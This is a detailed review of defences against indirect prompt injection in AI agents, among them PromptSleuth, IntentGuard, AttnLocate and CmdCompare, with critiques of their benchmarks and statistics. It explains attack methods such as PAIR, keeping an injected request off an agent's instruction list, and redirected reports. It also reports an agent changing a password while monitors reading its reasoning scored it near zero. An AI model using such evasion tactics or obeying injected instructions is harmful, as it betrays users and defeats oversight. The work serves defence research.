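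The paper's text swaps the two GPT-5-mini figures for PromptSleuth-Bench, giving a false positive rate of 0.07% and a false negative rate of 0.08%. The figures above follow the paper's table, and the difference is too small to matter. DataSentinel's figures have a larger inconsistency, since its false negative rates of 0%, 55% and 28% at the three levels cannot average to 66.69%, however many prompts each level contains. SecAlign's rates are hard to interpret because it is a method for fine-tuning the main model, not a detector.

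AgentDojo is the best test of the three because other researchers designed it and its tasks resemble an agent's work. PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini missed less than a third as many of its attacks as PromptArmor did, and raised fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that comparing tasks works, but the table does not list the model PromptArmor used, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

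The results on PromptSleuth-Bench are less persuasive, partly because PromptSleuth's developers wrote the new attacks. All seven prompts in their table of samples tell a translation assistant to output the same fixed word. The wording varies from fake system messages to threats, but the demand is plainly unrelated to translation. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, it tests PromptSleuth on the kind of attack it handles best.

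Wang, Zhang and Gu also take the low false negative rate to mean that PromptSleuth is almost always right when it flags something. That confuses the false negative rate with precision. If one text in a thousand were an attack, PromptSleuth would raise about 25 false alarms for every attack it caught, based on the AgentDojo rates for GPT-5-mini.

Many false alarms came from data that resembles a task. With GPT-4.1-mini, the detector often mistook such data for requests when a prompt combined several tasks and involved summarising. Switching to GPT-5-mini nearly eliminated these errors on PromptSleuth-Bench, and Wang, Zhang and Gu conclude that the weakness was in the model, not the method. On AgentDojo, however, the same switch reduced the false positive rate only from 2.85% to 2.40%.

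Even those figures may be optimistic for real use. Jia and colleagues point out in their work on AlignSentinel that AgentDojo's harmless texts mostly contain no instructions. A detector therefore has few chances there to wrongly flag helpful ones, such as a grammar tool's advice to "use active voice".

### Delay and the choice of model

A PromptSleuth check took 1.78 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 1.54 seconds for a trivial query. With GPT-5-mini, the check took 13.61 seconds and the trivial query took 5.60. PromptArmor was only slightly faster than PromptSleuth, at 1.63 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 13.15 with GPT-5-mini. An application that waits for the verdict before calling its main model would probably be delayed by the full time of the check, not just by the extra time over a trivial query.

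Wang, Zhang and Gu recommend GPT-4.1-mini as the best balance of speed, accuracy and cost, but on their own benchmark the version using that model flagged about one harmless prompt in seven. The near-perfect results came from a different version, which they advise against using when speed matters.

GPT-4.1-mini did better in a smaller experiment than in the main table, making no errors on 57 harmless and 43 malicious prompts from PromptSleuth-Bench. At the main table's false positive rate, it should have flagged about eight of the harmless prompts, and the chance of flagging none would be roughly one in 7,000. Probably either the small sample was easier than the full benchmark or the set-up was different.

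The smallest models did worse. GPT-4.1-nano missed 44.2% of the attacks in the same experiment, often because it summarised the data as tasks and overlooked the injected instruction. Asking for explanations did not reliably help. In a separate comparison, asking for them raised GPT-4.1-mini's false negative rate from 0% to 14.9%. Wang, Zhang and Gu suggest that the pipeline already breaks the reasoning into steps, so a written explanation distracts the model.

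### How finely to describe a task

A label of two to five words discards most of a request. Let g(x) be the label for request x. If an honest request x and a malicious request x′ have the same label,

g(x) = g(x′),

then any rule that uses only labels must treat them alike. Short labels make PromptSleuth insensitive to rewording, but they also make it insensitive to details that determine whether an action is harmful.

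Wang, Zhang and Gu attribute the few attacks that are still missed to this problem. The model may give "write an email" and "send an email" the same label, although a user can correct a draft but not a sent message. They also found that AgentDojo includes attacks that differ from the user's task by one detail, such as booking the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest. Under the published prompt, the model should treat opposite tasks as unrelated, but it can do so only if the summary includes the price condition.

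*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. One injection redirects the report to the attacker. Another adds the attacker as a second recipient, so the supervisor still gets the report and the user may not notice. The task description "send report" fits the user's request and both attacks equally well.

A fuller description can separate many of these cases. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare tool calls with the user's request by action, target and constraint. They argue that an injection typically adds an unauthorised operation, changes the target of an authorised one or violates a condition on how to carry it out. The table below applies these three categories to the examples above and to another from *The Devil is in the Context*, in which an injection makes the agent misreport an invoice total.

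| User's task | Injected change | Possible shared label | What a fuller description would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email | Send it | Handle email | Action |
| Send a report to a supervisor | Send it to the attacker too | Send report | Target |
| Book the cheapest hotel | Book the most expensive | Book hotel | Constraint |
| Summarise an invoice for $500 | Give the total as $50 | Summarise invoice | Nothing, unless the record includes the content of the answer |

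Adding a target field works best when the user names the target. In AgentDojo's task of paying a bill in a file, for example, the user's request contains no account number to compare.

More detail also brings more false alarms, because users state goals and rarely list the steps. A detector that compared every tool call with the literal request would flag the search for a free meeting room. AgentTracer therefore adds a knowledge base of supporting operations that a request normally involves. Yao and colleagues built it to investigate incidents, not to prevent them. It starts from a tool call that an auditor considers suspicious and works backwards through the agent's logs. It found where the injection entered in 94.2% of cases, but that figure does not measure how well the same comparison would detect attacks in progress.

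The description of the permitted task matters as much. In the supplier's invoice email, the requested action is to change a payee's bank account. If the permitted task is "summarise invoices", a strict comparison should flag the change. If the task is instead labelled "manage supplier payments", based on an operator's system prompt, the change looks like ordinary work. Wang, Zhang and Gu advise operators to state more clearly what the model may and may not do. That would help with a narrow chatbot, but a general assistant needs broad permissions, and its user's requests change from one message to the next.

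The paper is also inconsistent about how close two tasks must be to count as related. One version of the prompt requires them to be "the same or similar", while another requires only a semantic or functional connection. Under the looser definition, summarising an invoice and changing the bank details for paying it could count as related.

### Attackers who know about PromptSleuth

PromptSleuth's threat model allows the attacker to send unlimited prompts and learn from the responses. The experiments do not include such an attacker. Wang, Zhang and Gu say their multi-task prompts simulate adaptive behaviour, but they did not revise those prompts in response to PromptSleuth's verdicts.

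Later studies have not filled the gap. A study by He and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against seven defences, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including PromptArmor and DataSentinel. Neither study tested PromptSleuth or Task Shield. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) used a simulated filter modelled on PromptSleuth, and the filter let through 76% of encoded or otherwise obfuscated attacks. Those attacks were also fixed rather than adapted to the defence, and the result is weak evidence of how the real system would perform.

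An adaptive attacker might word the injected task so that the model omits it from the summary or gives it a harmless label. The attacker could also influence the relatedness judgement by presenting the injected task as a step in the permitted one. Geng and colleagues found that defences perform poorly when the injected task actually resembles the user's.

He and colleagues agree that the user's task is a good reference point, because an attacker who rewrites the injection cannot change it. Their defence, however, trains the agent to check its actions against that task instead of summarising the untrusted text. PromptSleuth's permitted task is equally stable, but PromptSleuth compares it with a label derived from the untrusted text, which an attacker can keep rewriting until the model gives it a harmless label.

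## IntentGuard, which lists the instructions a model intends to follow

IntentGuard, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the agent's own model list the instructions it is about to follow, then finds where each one came from. It treats any instruction from untrusted text as an injection. PromptSleuth, by contrast, summarises the requests in a text whether or not the agent would follow them.

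Suppose a student asks an agent which emails need a reply, and one is from a lecturer explaining how to submit the homework. The detector that Wen, Wang and colleagues propose in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* looks for instructions in external text, so it has good reason to flag the lecturer's email. Kang and colleagues consider such an alarm unnecessary unless the agent starts to submit the homework. They say a model intends to follow an instruction if it will act on it, which doesn't imply that the model has motives.

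### From a list to a source to a response

IntentGuard first has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, each of which should correspond to a passage in its input. Software then searches the input for the source of each instruction. The operator has already labelled every part of the input as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest set-up, the system prompt and the user's request are trusted, and all tool results are untrusted.

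If an item matches untrusted text, IntentGuard in alert mode asks the user to confirm the instruction. In recovery mode, it masks the matching passage and runs the model again, so the user's task can continue uninterrupted. If the student did want the agent to follow the lecturer's instructions, the student would have to confirm once in alert mode, but recovery mode would mask the text that the agent needed.

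IntentGuard never compares an instruction with the user task. Its extraction record holds requested actions, ideally in the original words, and their provenance, but has no field for the goal or authority claims. In the earlier invoice case, a model that planned to change the supplier's bank details would list that change, and the search would lead to the supplier's email regardless of the director's supposed approval.

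IntentGuard would not detect a false account number in a bill that the user has asked the agent to pay, because it lists only instructions and the number is data.

### Getting a reasoning model to write the list

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and that text often mentions the instructions they plan to follow. Asking for a list of these instructions in the system prompt is not enough, because models don't reliably keep to the format. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports more generally that many models that follow instructions in their answers fail to follow them in their reasoning.

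Kang and colleagues therefore borrow a technique from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), in which software writes part of the model's reasoning and the model continues from there. In one of Wu and Xiang's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model had to ignore an unrelated instruction planted in its data. It did so 34.8% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% of the time when software inserted guidance at the start of its reasoning.

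IntentGuard shapes the reasoning in three ways:

- **At the start.** Software writes an opening sentence in which the model undertakes to repeat every instruction it needs to follow, then opens the first list item. The model tends to continue the pattern.
- **At the end.** When the model produces the marker that closes its reasoning, software replaces the marker with a sentence about checking the list again. The model then writes a final list, which can record a change of mind. The replacement also stops an attacker from making the model end its reasoning early without writing a list.
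- **By example.** The prompt includes a sample of the reasoning that the model should imitate.

Kang and colleagues tried three kinds of sample. One shows only the format. In another, the model considers a planted request and drops it from the final list. In the third, which was the most effective, a user wants a lunch added to the calendar, and a tool result contains a request to email someone else first. The opening list has only the lunch, the model then accepts the extra request in its reasoning, and the final list includes both. The model learns from this sample to disclose that it will obey an injection, not to resist it, because later steps are supposed to deal with the injection.

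By default, IntentGuard checks every item in either list. The same model produces the list and the response in one pass, which adds little delay and avoids relying on a second model that might react differently to the text. The model has therefore already read the attacker's text when it writes the list.

### Tracing an instruction by word overlap

To find the source of each listed instruction, IntentGuard compares the instruction with overlapping windows of the input. Each window is half as long as the instruction and starts an eighth of the instruction's length after the previous one. IntentGuard scores the windows with the token set ratio, which ignores word order and repetition. The windows that pass a threshold, 0.7 by default, are together taken as the source.

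As the documentation for levitate's *lev_token_set_ratio* explains, the measure sorts the words of two texts into shared words and leftovers, makes three comparisons between the resulting strings, and returns the highest score. Let c be the length in characters of the shared words and r the length of the window's leftover words, counting the spaces between words. In RapidFuzz, an open-source library for matching text, the comparison between the shared words and the whole window gives

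score = 2c / (2c + r + 1).

The extra 1 is the space between the two groups of words. A window with no leftover words scores 1, even if it contains only half the instruction. Kang and colleagues name the measure but not the software, so the example below uses RapidFuzz's version.

For example, the supplier's email might say "Please change our account number before the next payment run." This example ignores capitals and punctuation and measures length in words. If the model lists the eight words from "change" to "payment", each window has four words and the search moves one word at a time. The window "change our account number" scores 1, as do the next four. The window "please change our account" has one leftover word, so c = 18, r = 6 and the score is 36/43, or 0.84. That window and the last one also pass, so the search finds the whole sentence.

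The results change if the model uses its own words. All three versions in the table have eight words.

| Instruction as the model lists it | Highest score | Text traced to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Change our account number before the next payment | 1.00 | The whole sentence |
| Change our bank details before the next payment | 1.00 | "number before the next payment run" |
| Update the supplier's bank details before paying again | 0.63 | None |

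In the second row, alert mode would still warn the user, but recovery mode would leave "Please change our account" in the email. In the third row, the best window is "number before the next", which shares only "before" and "the" with the listed instruction, so the search finds no source. IntentGuard treats an instruction without an untrusted source as legitimate. A more cautious rule would require every listed instruction to match trusted text, but would raise false alarms whenever the model paraphrased the user.

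Paraphrasing seems to have been rare in the experiments. Kang and colleagues compared the traced passages with the true sources by dividing the text the two had in common by all the text that either covered. The result was between 0.973 and 0.990 for all nine combinations of window size and threshold. They also tried embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers and should handle paraphrase better. With Qwen3-32B, attack success was 9.4% with embeddings, which took 0.274 seconds to trace, and 9.2% with word overlap, which took 0.075 seconds. If the model had often reworded the instructions, embeddings should have had a clear advantage.

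An attacker might still get the model to reword the injected request, perhaps by writing it in a language that the model translates when it makes the list. The attacks that Kang and colleagues describe are meant to keep the request off the list, not to change its wording.

Word overlap could also raise false alarms. With a two-word instruction, each window is a single word, so one matching word anywhere in a tool result scores 1. An email that quotes the user's own request would also match.

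### Results on AgentDojo and Mind2Web

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on AdvAgent's version of Mind2Web. They used two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, and mostly ran IntentGuard in recovery mode.

The simplest attack used AgentDojo's fixed templates. Beam search and GCG automatically search for effective wording, and GCG needs access to the model's weights because it uses the model's gradients. In PAIR, an attacking model reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt and revises the injection. Kang and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence. Against IntentGuard, PAIR's goal was to keep the request out of the agent's plan and still get the action carried out. PromptArmor, the judge described earlier, ran on the same model as the agent.

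Each cell gives the attack success rate with no defence, with PromptArmor and with IntentGuard.

| Test and model | Template | Beam search | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 46.8 / 25.9 / 4.3% | 48.2 / 30.4 / 3.9% | 62.4 / 27.8 / 3.9% | 72.3 / 65.9 / 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 49.1 / 27.8 / 5.1% | 50.7 / 31.7 / 4.7% | 64.2 / 30.2 / 4.9% | 73.1 / 67.1 / 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 46.2 / 25.1 / 5.2% | 48.8 / 29.6 / 4.7% | 63.5 / 28.7 / 5.6% | 100 / 67.2 / 8.5% |
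| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 48.3 / 26.6 / 6.1% | 49.7 / 31.1 / 5.8% | 62.1 / 29.6 / 6.4% | 72.6 / 66.1 / 10.9% |

PAIR was the hardest attack to stop, and the gap between the two defences was largest against it. PromptArmor hardly helped against PAIR on AgentDojo. The paper cites the two Mind2Web results for PAIR as examples of reductions of over 90%, but one of them, a fall from 72.6% to 10.9%, is a reduction of 85%.

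IntentGuard also helped the model complete more of the users' tasks during attacks. Under PAIR on Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B completed none of its tasks without a defence and 69.5% with IntentGuard. On AgentDojo, utility under the same attack was 46.4% without a defence and 68.7% with IntentGuard.

Without an attack, utility on AgentDojo was 77.3% (75 of 97 tasks) for Qwen3-32B and 64.9% (63 of 97) for gpt-oss-20B, both with and without IntentGuard. It is a little surprising that both models tied exactly, because IntentGuard changes the reasoning on every run, and separate runs usually vary by a few tasks. On Mind2Web, utility with IntentGuard fell from 84.0% to 81.0% for Qwen3-32B and rose from 74.0% to 74.5% for gpt-oss-20B.

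IntentGuard raised no false alarms on clean tasks in either test. Given the number of tasks, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3% on AgentDojo (97 tasks) and about 0.7% on Mind2Web (440 tasks). PromptArmor raised no false alarms either, which suggests that the clean tasks were easy for detectors. AgentDojo also has few cases like the lecturer's email, where IntentGuard should have its main advantage.

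The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the system, used Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo against PAIR. Attack success was about 30% with only the opening list, below 20% with only the final list, and below 10% with both.

### Whether the list matches what the model does

IntentGuard can trace only the instructions that the model lists. To check the lists, Kang and colleagues compared them with what Qwen3-32B did under the PAIR attack. They used AgentDojo's checks to tell whether the model had carried out each user or injected instruction.

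| | Not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The lists were right about 83.8% of the instructions. In another 5.3% of cases, the model listed an instruction but did not complete it. Manual inspection showed that it had tried but made a mistake with the tool, so Kang and colleagues count only the remaining 10.9% as unfaithful.

That percentage overstates how reliable the lists are for security, because most of the correct cases are instructions that the model neither listed nor followed. The model followed 30.2% of the instructions, and 36% of those (10.9% of the total) were missing from its list. A defence that depends on the list could not trace them.

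The table combines users' instructions with attackers', so the 36% is not the share of successful injections that escaped. Its totals are also hard to reconcile with the main results. If each attack case contributed one user instruction and one attacker instruction, the reported utility of 68.7% and attack success rate of 9.2% would mean that the model carried out about 39% of them, not 30.2%. The table must count instructions in some other way, so the attack success rate is a better guide to how often the defence failed.

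Work on free-form reasoning helps explain why one list is not enough. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo runs to the point where the agent had read an injection, then continued each run several times from there. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 91% of the variance in whether it obeyed the injection was fixed by that point. With reasoning, the share fell to 62%. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for only about a third of the remaining variance. A list at the start may therefore come before the model's action is determined, which fits the better results from the final list.

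Some decisions did not appear in the agent's written reasoning. In one banking run, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the injected text in its reasoning, yet it changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from that point. Six monitors that read the reasoning gave it scores near zero. The agent had no instruction to list its plans, so IntentGuard's final check might have revealed the request, but the example shows that ordinary reasoning can omit the most important information.

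*Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) provides some evidence in the other direction, from 20 reasoning traces produced by one model. The model stated an intent to ignore the injection in all 17 traces from runs that resisted it, and an intent to follow it in all three traces from successful attacks. Three successful attacks are a very small sample, and the study's totals imply a fourth that succeeded with an empty trace. The scenarios were also fixed and did not include an attacker trying to keep the intent out of the reasoning.

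*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which models misquoted an instruction that was still in their input. The researchers edited the models' internal activations to replace the topic of the user's request with an unrelated one. When they made the models quote the request, the answer contained the false topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. This is not evidence that an injection could have the same effect, because an attacker who can only write an email cannot edit activations.

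### Whether an attacker can stay off the list

Kang and colleagues argue that most adaptive attacks add instructions that persuade the model to obey and to avoid the defence, for instance by leaving the malicious request off the list. They expect IntentGuard to capture these extra instructions too, because it captures every instruction the model intends to follow.

Attackers do write text of this kind. In a test of another defence, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that an automated attacker had added orders not to modify or sanitise its request. But the argument assumes that the list is complete, which is what the attacker is trying to prevent. A model that obeys an order to leave out a request may leave out the order too. The attacker could also state as fact, instead of giving an order, that the user's task normally includes an extra step. The model might then list only the user's task, which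 the search would trace to a trusted source.

The experiments support IntentGuard better than the argument does. Even with advice to present its request as a routine part of the user's task, the PAIR attacker succeeded in only 8.5% to 10.9% of cases. This is good evidence that the method makes these attacks much harder on two open models, but weaker evidence about other models or about attackers who target the search for sources. IntentGuard's developers also designed the attacks themselves, and independent adaptive tests, covered later, can give quite different results.

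IntentGuard also needs control over the model's reasoning. Jia, Liu and colleagues note that many web agents run on closed services that don't let customers see the reasoning or write its opening words. Only the companies that run those services could add the method. Switching on reasoning to use IntentGuard could also make some models easier to attack. In the same study, reasoning reduced attack success for Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62% to 80%.

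### Finding the source without asking the model

Other methods trace an action to its source without relying on the model's own account. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, which examines the attention weights between a proposed tool call and the external text. A small neural network finds the start and end of the passage that guided the call. AttnLocate then looks up who supplied the passage and flags the call if that source has less authority than the call requires.

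Across several open models, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of successful attacks with a false positive rate of 6.7%. Its detection rate was 97.2% for inputs of at most 256 tokens but 85.7% for inputs of more than 2,048, and agents often read much more than that. AttnLocate and IntentGuard were tested differently, so their error rates are not directly comparable. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals, and attention to a piece of text does not prove that the text influenced the model. In the experiment with edited activations, the models still attended to the true request while acting on the false one.

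Two other methods test influence by changing the input. *CausalArmor* (2026) focuses on privileged actions, such as sending or writing, and treats each tool result as one unit. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), CausalArmor removes untrusted units to estimate how much each one influenced the agent, then cleans those with too much control. AttriGuard reruns the agent with a version of the external text that has less power to direct it, and checks each proposed tool call separately. AttriGuard works with closed models such as Gemini 2.5 because it doesn't need access to the reasoning or attention weights. It is less informative when the injected request matches what the user wanted, since the agent may make the same call in both runs.

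## CmdCompare and other tests of extraction against a direct verdict

PromptSleuth and IntentGuard outperformed rival defences, but they differ from those rivals in several ways, so their results do not show whether extracting a request before judging it improves the judgement. A clean test would give one model the same text, user task and amount of computation, and compare the verdicts it gives directly with those it gives after writing the request down. No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. In the closest ones, extraction did better, mainly for weaker models.

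### The Mind2Web-Injection test set

*Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, as guards for a web agent. The guard receives the user's typed instruction and a screenshot of the page. It must decide whether any text on the page would divert the agent from the instruction, and mark where that text is.

Lee and Choi built their test set, Mind2Web-Injection, from 2,092 screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment pages. A model wrote up to five harmless user instructions for each page, such as a question about the nightly rate for a deluxe room. For each instruction, another model wrote three short texts in a similar style. The divergent text conflicts with the instruction, the aligned text makes a request consistent with it, and the neutral text is unrelated page copy. Software then added one of the three to the screenshot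 and recorded its position.

This produced 9,954 pairs of an instruction and a screenshot. Of these, 62% contain divergent texts (the only ones that count as attacks), 24% aligned texts and 14% neutral texts.

Lee and Choi also made 6,168 matched pairs of screenshots. Each attack screenshot is paired with a harmless version that has the same page, user instruction, text position and visual style, but shows the aligned text instead of the divergent text. A detector that relies on how an injected command looks will flag both. To classify both correctly, a detector should have to read the command and compare it with the user's instruction.

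### Correct verdicts with the wrong evidence

Lee and Choi gave six models the same prompt and scored them in several ways. Average precision measures how well a model ranks attacks above harmless cases, and random ranking would score 0.620. Evidence-aligned detection (EAD) counts an attack only if the model both flags it and marks the right place:

EAD = share of attacks flagged × share of flagged attacks marked correctly.

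A mark is correct if its overlap with the true region is at least 30% of the area that the two cover together.

The last column below comes from a test of whether the verdict depends on the user's instruction. For each attack a model caught, Lee and Choi took the command the model had quoted as evidence and wrote a new user instruction endorsing exactly that command, which changes the correct verdict from divergent to aligned.

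| Model | Average precision | EAD | Verdict changed when the user endorsed the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 64.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 42.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 4.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 1.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 20.1% | 89.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout had almost the same average precision, but Qwen's EAD was nine times as high. Llama often gave the right verdict while marking an unrelated part of the page. A defence that masks the marked region, as IntentGuard's recovery mode masks suspect text, would then hide unrelated content and leave the injection in place.

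Much of this gap comes from errors in drawing boxes, though, since Llama quoted the right text 91.3% of the time when it caught an attack. Lee and Choi used this ability to read text in a repair called ReadGate, which draws the model's box on the page and asks the model to transcribe the text inside. If the transcription doesn't match the earlier quote, software rebuilds the box. Under a stricter 50% overlap rule, ReadGate raised the share of Llama's boxes that were correct from 3.8% to 32.7%.

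ReadGate also provides a small direct comparison between extraction and a verdict. An earlier version asked the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the quoted text was inside the box. The model approved so many wrong boxes that rebuilding every box worked better. Asking for a transcription instead removed most of these false approvals.

Qwen3-VL-32B marked the right text in 94% of the attacks it caught, the best rate of the six. But in the test with changed instructions, where the user had asked for the command, it still classed the command as a diversion in about four cases in ten.

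### How CmdCompare works

CmdCompare tries to fix that weakness by giving the comparison its own step:

1. **Quote.** The model sees the screenshot but not the user's instruction, and copies out any text that might be an injection.
2. **Extract.** A text-only call reduces the quote to one short command, or answers "none" if the text only gives information. This call doesn't include the user's instruction either.
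3. **Compare.** Another text-only call contains the user's instruction, A, and the extracted command, B. The model answers whether an agent that does B instead of A would deviate from what A asks.

Suppose the user asks for a hotel's nightly rate and a banner tells visitors to join the loyalty scheme. The extracted command is "join the loyalty scheme", and doing that instead of looking up the rate is a deviation. If the user had asked to join the scheme, following the same command would not be a deviation.

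A simpler design would show the model the quote and the user's instruction right after the quoting step and ask whether the text diverts the agent. Lee and Choi argue that isolating the text is not enough, because the model can still base its answer on how suspicious the text looks. A command styled as a system notice looks suspicious even if it says exactly what the user wants. CmdCompare's final call leaves out the image, the original wording and any mention of a suspicious page, so the model compares only two plain instructions.

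Lee and Choi give no results for the simpler design, so we don't know how much worse it is. But their analysis of false alarms supports the argument. For five of the six models, between 78% and 97% of false alarms came from quoting the added text without properly checking it against the user's instruction. For the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, 77% came from ordinary parts of the page.

CmdCompare extracts only requested actions. This helps in the earlier invoice example, because the finance director's supposed approval would not reach the final call and so could not affect it. But if the supplier had written only "Our bank details have changed", the extraction step could reasonably return "none". The message would then pass, although an agent might still act on it.

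### What CmdCompare changed

Each cell below gives the rate for the original detector, then the rate with CmdCompare.

| Model | Verdict changed when the user endorsed the command | Attacks flagged | Harmless twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 99.9% / 98.7% | 73.4% / 70.0% | 16.6% / 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.7% / 73.1% | 48.2% / 70.1% | 19.8% / 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.2% / 88.2% | 54.1% / 74.4% | 27.5% / 35.1% |
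| Llama-4-Scout | 29.9% / 91.2% | 40.3% / 60.6% | 18.6% / 24.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.9% / 27.0% | 63.4% / 76.0% | 60.1% / 63.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.8% / 99.3% | 42.1% / 40.0% | 31.0% / 11.1% |

Llama improved most when the user's instruction changed. It had usually quoted the right command but failed to relate it to the instruction, which is the failure CmdCompare targets. However, this test is easy for CmdCompare. It compares the user's instruction with a command taken from a quote, and the two should be close paraphrases because the new instruction endorses the quoted command.

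Gemma-3-27B got worse. Lee and Choi attribute this to bad quotes, since only 42.5% of its quotes contained the right text. That may not be the whole explanation, because the new instruction presents whatever the model quoted as correct, even when it is wrong.

The twins are a harder test because the user's instruction stays the same and the text on the page changes. Lee and Choi measured how often each version passed the harmless twin of an attack it had caught. With CmdCompare, this rate rose from 46.3% to 79.9% for Gemma-4-31B, but fell from 69.5% to 56.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 60.8% to 56.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It changed by less than two percentage points for the other three models. They conclude that CmdCompare helps diagnose a model's errors but is not a general fix.

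That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, because the measure ignores the extra attacks that CmdCompare caught. Averaging the share of attacks flagged and the share of twins passed gives each version's accuracy on an even mix of the two, where guessing would score 50%. CmdCompare raised this accuracy by 4 to 9 points for all five open models. Llama, for example, went from 60.9% to 68.2%. GPT-5.6-luna fell from 78.4% to 76.2% but remained well ahead of the others. Explicit comparison therefore seems to help models that compare badly on their own and to do little for a model that already compares well. Lowering the original detectors' thresholds might have produced some of the same gain, since most of them flagged only about half of the attacks.

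CmdCompare's extra detections came with more false alarms. Qwen3-VL-32B flagged a third of the harmless twins when using CmdCompare, up from a fifth. Lee and Choi blame the wording of the final question, which treats any different action as a deviation. CmdCompare can therefore flag a supporting step that Task Shield's scores would allow, such as choosing dates to see a nightly rate.

Some correct verdicts also came without the comparison step. For 27.1% of the attacks that Gemma-4-31B caught, the quoting step found nothing suspicious in the twin. The model doesn't see the user's instruction in that step, so it must have reacted to a difference between the attack's text and the twin's. This means the twins are not perfectly matched, and part of Gemma-4's large improvement came from the kind of shortcut they were meant to prevent. The comparison step accounted for 60% of the twins that GPT-5.6-luna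 passed but only 15% of those that Gemma-3-27B passed.

Models generated nearly all of Mind2Web-Injection, with limited human checking, and the injected text appears only in an image. So the results are better evidence of how models compare instructions than of how often they would detect attacks on live pages.

### Structured and unstructured judges

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests structure in a different setting, where a judge approves or blocks an agent's proposed action. All five judges use GPT-5.4. The unstructured judge receives a definition of unsafe actions and a warning that web pages and tool results may contain injected instructions. It reasons step by step and ends with "safe" or "unsafe".

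The other judges add structure or computation. One receives a checklist for the type of action, which for a click covers whether the button exists, matches the task and comes from a safe source. Another must return a verdict, a supporting quotation and a trust label for each condition. A third takes a majority vote of five samples, and a fourth is prompted in an extra turn to reconsider possible attacks.

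| Judge | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 99.25% | 84.85% | 3.0 s |
| Checklist | 91.00% | about 85% | 4.0 s |
| Verdict, quotation and trust label per condition | 85.49% | 85.71% | 4.4 s |
| Majority of five samples | 87.56% | 100% | 42.9 s |
| Extra turn to reconsider | 79.27% | 71.43% | 15.1 s |

Wrongful approvals were about 14 points lower with structure than without it, and judging took 1.4 seconds longer. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues ran the unstructured judge on 500 tasks and the others on 200 tasks from AgentDojo.

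The harmless tasks were also very few. The percentages for the last three judges fit a split of 193 unsafe tasks and 7 harmless ones, since 85.71% is six out of seven and 71.43% is five out of seven. Zhang and colleagues say the extra turn made the judge more suspicious of everything, but with that split, the drop in harmless approvals from 85.71% to 71.43% would come from a single task.

The unstructured judge approved unsafe actions more often than harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues take the high approval rates as evidence that models are bad at judging trust, but the labels may be partly responsible. An agent with no defence has an unsafe action rate of 100% in this study, although models usually resist some of AgentDojo's injections. If the study counts an action as unsafe whenever the task contained an injection, even if the agent ignored it, a judge that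 rightly approved the action would be marked wrong. The differences between judges are more informative than the rates themselves.

Their study also suggests that a trust label is of little use if a model has to fill it in from the text alone. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled how well 150 claims from the agents' runs were supported, without seeing the records of where the supporting evidence came from. Its labels matched those based on the records in only 33.3% of cases.

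*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a structured judge that screens messages to Singapore's public-service chatbots. The judge first sets aside framing such as "for a novel" to find the core request. It then records a category of intent, the level of detail requested, any sign of a protective purpose and the likely harm. It must challenge its own draft answer before giving a verdict and a confidence level. It does not compare the request with a separate user task, because the user is the possible attacker.

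The test set contains 770 harmless messages from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks generated by an automated attacker. Le and colleagues tried seven models as judges, and their F1 scores ranged from 81.4 to 87.1. The version used in Singapore runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with an F1 of 84.4 and a delay of 1.5 seconds.

Le and colleagues used the jailbreak prompt from OpenAI Guardrails, an open software library, to get a direct verdict. With this prompt, the model gives a verdict and a confidence score, and optionally an explanation. The structured judge had a higher F1 than the direct prompt for every model, with or without the explanation.

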